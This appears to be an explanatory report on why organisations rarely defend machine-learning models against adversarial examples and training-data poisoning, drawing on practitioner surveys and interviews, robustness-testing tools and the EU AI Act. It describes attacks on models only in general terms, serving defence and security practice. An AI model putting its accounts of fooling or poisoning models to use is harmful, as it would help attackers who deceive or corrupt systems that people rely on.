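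This sample probably overstates adoption. Of the 28 organisations, 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, 18 had more than 1,000 employees, and none was a startup. The question also covered attacks other than adversarial examples. Asked which attack would hurt most, ten organisations chose poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and only two chose adversarial examples. Some of the three that secured their models may have been protecting them against other attacks. Even if the 25 had been a random sample, three positive answers would be compatible with a true share of about 3% to 31%.

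Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners, before the larger survey on attackers' access described earlier. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said that someone had got around their AI system in some way. That sounds like a lot of attacks on models, but most of the descriptions were of something else:

| What the respondent described | Replies |
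|---|---|
| Too vague to classify | 9 |
| A data breach | 6 |
| An ordinary attack, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Inputs that fooled a model | 3 |
| Corrupted training data | 2 |

Two of the three replies about fooled models concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Only the third described a fairly clear attack, in which job seekers used spam to game a recruitment system. The true number of attacks could be higher, since few organisations look for them and 35 of the respondents were academics without industry experience.

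The survey can't show how many organisations had a defence. Its list of seven security measures mixed documentation, guidelines and incident response with "mitigations" and security testing. A respondent could tick five of them even if their organisation hadn't changed its model or anything around it, and the researchers reported only how many measures people ticked. Respondents who knew about attacks on models ticked 3.5 on average, and the others ticked 2.7.

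Companies tended to have more measures in place if they had experienced attacks, expected a higher risk of future ones or had used models for longer, but larger companies did not tend to have more than smaller ones. Experiencing an attack may prompt a company to act, but companies with more measures may also notice more attacks.

Four respondents who considered adversarial examples irrelevant said they already had a defence. One of them listed access controls, logging and encryption. These keep outsiders away from the data, but they don't stop an attacker who is allowed to submit inputs, such as the sender of an email.

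Grosse and colleagues found many of their participants in Slack groups for practitioners, including one for users of IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Nine people they contacted declined to take part, mostly because they felt that they knew too little or that the subject didn't concern them. The sample therefore leans towards people who were already interested.

More recently, Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025) surveyed 30 people for *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, recruiting them through the researchers' own contacts, mailing lists and social media. They measured concern about security but didn't ask which defences people used. Nine people put adversarial attacks among their five main problems with models in use, while 19 chose silent failure, in which a model gives wrong answers without warning. Yet 23 agreed that it was crucial to check inputs for security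 violations. The ranking is more informative than this agreement because it made people choose between problems, whereas it is easy to agree that security matters.

### Why 20 out of 21 practitioners had no defence

The best evidence on what stops organisations from using defences comes from Mink and colleagues, who interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for an average of 80 minutes. Nearly half had never heard of attacks on models, and only one had implemented a defence.

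The researchers recruited through Upwork, a website where companies hire freelancers, and paid $89 per interview. The job offer didn't mention security, so it was less likely to attract people who already cared about it. But freelancers may know less than permanent staff about how a company handles security, and the participants were all aged 23 to 37. Many of them worked on models that forecast sales, valued property or recommended products. Few people would gain from fooling such models, so under the break-even rule some of these 20 practitioners may have been right not to have a defence.

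The researchers chose participants for variety, not to estimate how common defences are. Even if the 21 participants had been a random sample, one positive answer would be compatible with up to 24% of organisations using defences. The interviews are more useful for identifying obstacles, because the researchers continued until they heard no new ones. They group the obstacles into three barriers: practitioners have little reason to learn about the subject and little material to learn from, they can't assess their own risk, and their companies are organised around other goals.

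### No reason to learn, and little to learn from

Practitioners told Mink and colleagues that machine learning changes too fast for anyone to follow all of it, so they learn what a project, a compliance course or a degree requires. These almost never covered attacks on models. Compliance courses covered passwords and phishing, and the clients and managers who usually set project requirements were unlikely to know about these attacks either.

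Three participants had learned about adversarial machine learning in university courses. Each could name at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. Others had come across the subject by chance in podcasts or on social media, which also tended to cover attacks but not defences. Research papers cover defences, but several participants found the papers hard to understand and even harder to apply. One participant estimated that only one practitioner in ten could read them.

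That estimate came from a data scientist who worked for a defence intelligence agency and was the only participant to recall a project that explicitly dealt with attacks on models. The data scientist said that people in defence see such attacks all the time, but that a company like Facebook cares more about keeping users on its platform and that many commercial engineers think of the threat as a "boogeyman".

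The contrast is too simple, though it is plausible because military systems have determined enemies. Facebook has several layers of defence against spammers, as Apruzzese and colleagues described. Military clients often failed to ask for protection, and the data scientist's team had to insist on it and convince data suppliers that the attacks were real. Working for the military evidently doesn't guarantee that someone knows about the problem, since another participant, whose work included radar for a defence contractor, regarded computer science and cybersecurity as "completely separate fields".

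### No way to tell whether a system is at risk

Only one of the 21 participants had tested a model against deliberate attacks before releasing it, and none monitored a model in use for attacks. They did test their models in other ways. For example, one team leader invited colleagues to try any input they liked and promised a treat to whoever broke the model. Manual testing like this can find simple failures, but it is unlikely to find the small, precise changes to an input that an automated search would.

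Some participants misunderstood the threat and so believed they were safe. One worked for a company that let outsiders submit inputs to its models over the internet, which is enough access for a black-box attack. This participant thought an attacker would first have to break into the company's servers to use an adversarial example. Another, at a bank, relied on the security team as the first line of defence, although that team had never worked on a project with the data scientists.

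Siva Kumar and colleagues found a similar misunderstanding among security staff. Many assumed that widely used machine-learning libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already resisted attacks, because large companies had released and presumably tested them. Several developers interviewed by Mink and colleagues said they would add a defence if these libraries offered one. If a company employs both, its developers may be waiting for protection that its security staff think the libraries already provide.

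### Other goals come first

When Mink and colleagues asked who was responsible for protecting models, participants named the security programmers, the IT department, the web developers and the owner of the company. Only one reported having a team dedicated to it. Several didn't know how colleagues had collected or checked the data they worked with, so they lacked a view of the whole system.

Time and money were also obstacles. Some projects were too short for anyone to learn about defences, let alone build one. The defence data scientist estimated that a company would need three or four specialists, at a total cost of millions of dollars a year. This is one person's guess, and it is for an expert team. Many companies could start with cheaper measures, such as limits on queries.

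Participants disagreed about whether customers would accept a less accurate model in exchange for security. One thought customers would if an attack could ruin the project. Another said that a bank would not, because errors cost it money, and that the security staff would have to adapt.

A later study weakly supports the finding that accuracy is the main worry. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports that 68% of professionals, about eight of the 12 people sampled, expected security practices to affect a model's accuracy. The researchers recruited participants at a conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni network. They describe the expected effect as an "impact" on accuracy, which doesn't establish how large a loss participants feared or whether they had ever measured one.

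The study also doesn't directly compare industry and academia, because its academic half consisted of 15 students who tried two hacking exercises and answered different questions. Among the professionals, those with a security background were more concerned about attacks on models, while Kakkad and colleagues found no such link for a machine learning background. This fits the interviews, but 12 people are too few to establish it.

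An unchecked belief that every defence must reduce accuracy can stop organisations from adopting any. A team that rejected all defences because adversarial training made Gmail's attachment sorter less accurate would miss options that sacrifice less accuracy, such as keyed scrambling and RETVec.

### Testing tools that nobody updates

None of the interviewees knew of a ready-made tool for defending a model, although free ones had existed for years. Tools also need maintenance, because machine-learning libraries change and attackers develop new methods. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, examined 28 tools on the software-sharing site GitHub. On 21 January 2026, only five were active, meaning someone had changed the main version of the code within the previous 180 days. Another 22 were inactive, and the owner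 of the remaining one had closed it to changes.

The active tools were the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, SecML-Malware, SecML-Torch, ASTRA-RL and LLMart. The researchers counted 37 defences in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and none in the other four. A company that wants to add a defence from a maintained tool in this group can therefore use only the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, though it can use the others for testing.

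A tool's popularity is a poor guide to whether it is maintained. CleverHans had more than 6,400 stars on GitHub, the most of any tool in the study, but its last change was in 2023. Siva Kumar and colleagues had described it in 2020 as one of the main tools for testing models. Microsoft's Counterfit was also inactive.

An inactive tool may still work. An attack that fooled a model in 2023 doesn't become ineffective just because its code hasn't changed, and a small, finished tool may need few updates. But an inactive tool may eventually stop running with current software, or it may miss newer attacks and let a model pass an outdated test. The study also leaves out PyRIT and garak, so it doesn't cover every tool a company could use.

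Owotogbe and colleagues estimate that half of such testing tools become inactive within about 3.4 years of their first release, and that only 30% are still active after five years. A company that supports a product for ten years should therefore expect to replace its testing tool or maintain a copy itself.

### What the EU AI Act requires

A law could remove the first barrier by giving companies a reason to learn. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their use. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists adversarial examples, data and model poisoning, and confidentiality breaches among the attacks that providers should take measures to prevent.

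The EU AI Act deals with adversarial examples under cybersecurity. In Article 15, "robustness" mainly means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies, whereas machine-learning researchers also use the word for resistance to attackers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte and colleagues, tries to reconcile the legal and technical terms and identifies shortcomings in the provisions. A report on a system's legal "robustness" may cover only broken sensors and noisy data, so a buyer may need to look in the cybersecurity documents for evidence about attackers.

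Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum robust accuracy or require any particular technique. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that measures must suit the risks and circumstances, and that providers must address the listed attacks only "where appropriate". This flexibility is sensible, since a single threshold could not suit both a medical scanner and a system that ranks job applications. But it also lets a company argue that its system needs no specific defence, and its staff may not know enough to judge whether that's true.

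The requirements do not apply yet. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment adopted in July moved the main date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. That date covers systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys, the date is 2 August 2028. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must instead write similar requirements for industrial machinery into the separate machinery rules.

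The delay was partly due to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. However, Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says that the new dates are fixed and will apply even if the standards are still missing. It adds that a system on the market before the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its provider later changes the design significantly. A company could therefore keep selling an undefended model for years. If adding a defence counted as a significant change, the rule might even discourage the company from adding one.

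Most products with well-documented defences seem to fall outside Article 15. Legal 500's list of high-risk areas doesn't include spam filters, malware scanners or email assistants. A different part of the Act covers the large models behind AI assistants, and it includes cybersecurity obligations for the most powerful ones. The amendment did not delay that part.

### Standards, medical devices and military contracts

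Technical standards could define "appropriate" in terms a company can test, but the existing ones mostly describe a process. ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for information security, calls for companies to assess how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do. ISO/IEC 30107-3, the liveness standard, specifies how to measure attacks but leaves the choice of defence to the company. The aviation standard for machine learning is still a draft.

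Until the European standards are ready, companies can use checklists such as *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS. It turns the legal article it is named after into yes-or-no questions, including whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. This would help with the second barrier, because a company would at least have to run a test. But a provider could truthfully answer yes even if the model failed the tests, so a buyer should also ask for the results.

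In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on medical devices with AI. It listed inputs designed to fool a model among the security threats that makers should consider. Such guidance is not legally binding, and it leaves makers to propose suitable protection and justify their choice when they apply for approval.

Military procurement may be no stricter. The defence data scientist in the interviews said clients often set no requirement concerning adversarial attacks, though this is one person's account and doesn't show what current contracts require. Siva Kumar and colleagues noted in 2020 that suppliers of critical software to the US government had to undergo red teaming, but the requirement covered conventional software, and hardly any company was then red teaming its models.

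It is unknown whether any of these rules has led a company to adopt a technique. Microsoft and Google cited attackers as the reason for the defences in their anti-malware and email products, and none of the deployments described earlier is known to have resulted from a legal requirement. Article 15 can't yet have forced anyone to act, although some companies may be preparing for it.

There is better evidence that requirements can change what people learn. One participant interviewed by Mink and colleagues took security courses only because large clients expected the certificates. Those courses didn't cover attacks on models, and the researchers knew of no certificate that did. A client that wanted such attacks covered would have had to set its own requirement.

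### What an organisation can do

The first step is to make one person responsible for each model, since unclear responsibility was one of the most concrete problems in the interviews. This person doesn't have to do all the work. In a table of possible attacks, *Who is Responsible for Adversarial Defense?* (Gupta and Dasgupta, 2021) assigns the inputs to software developers, the network to security staff and the model itself to data scientists. When the work is divided this way, the person responsible for the model has to notice any task that hasn't been assigned.

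The owner needs time for the job and the authority to delay a release. In 2020, only six of the 28 organisations that Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed were ready to assign staff to the problem, and all six were large companies or government bodies. A small company could give the role to a data scientist for a few hours a month, with a named contact in the security team. If the company buys its models, the owner's main job is to question the vendor and control what the product can do.

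The owner should then use the break-even rule to decide whether the system needs a defence. If it doesn't, a short note of the reasons will help later, because the model's use may change, for example from forecasting sales to setting customer prices. If it does need one, the project's requirements should include a robustness target alongside those for speed and accuracy. Practitioners mostly learn what their projects require, so a written target also gives them a reason to study robustness.

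A robustness target needs to be specific enough for a test to show whether the system has missed it. "The model must be robust" is too vague, because it lets the team choose any test. For a system that checks identity documents, the target might be that an attacker who knows the defence and has 100 attempts gets no more than 2% of forgeries accepted, while the system wrongly rejects no more than 1% of genuine documents.

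A company should decide before development starts how much accuracy it will give up for a defence and whose budget will bear the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank's model assesses 200,000 loan applications a year, and a defence lowers clean accuracy by half a percentage point. The model then makes 1,000 more wrong decisions, which at $150 each cost the bank $150,000. If the defence also prevents $400,000 of fraud, the bank gains $250,000 before running costs. But if the bank judges its data scientists only on accuracy and credits the savings to its fraud department, the data scientists have good reason to oppose the defence, whereas a shared budget lets both teams see the gain.

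Before accepting any loss, the team should look for a defence that avoids it, such as limiting queries or running a monotonic model alongside the existing one. Such defences also help companies that can't afford specialists.

The owner should schedule new tests for every release and at fixed intervals in between. None of the practitioners in the interviews monitored their models for attacks, so without a schedule nobody would have noticed that a defence had stopped working. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest adding attack tests to the automatic checks that software already has to pass before release. Searching for new attacks takes more work and can happen less often, perhaps once a year.

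Each test record should include the versions of the model and the testing tool, as Owotogbe and colleagues recommend. If the tool later becomes inactive, the owner can see which results depend on it and repeat those tests with a newer tool.
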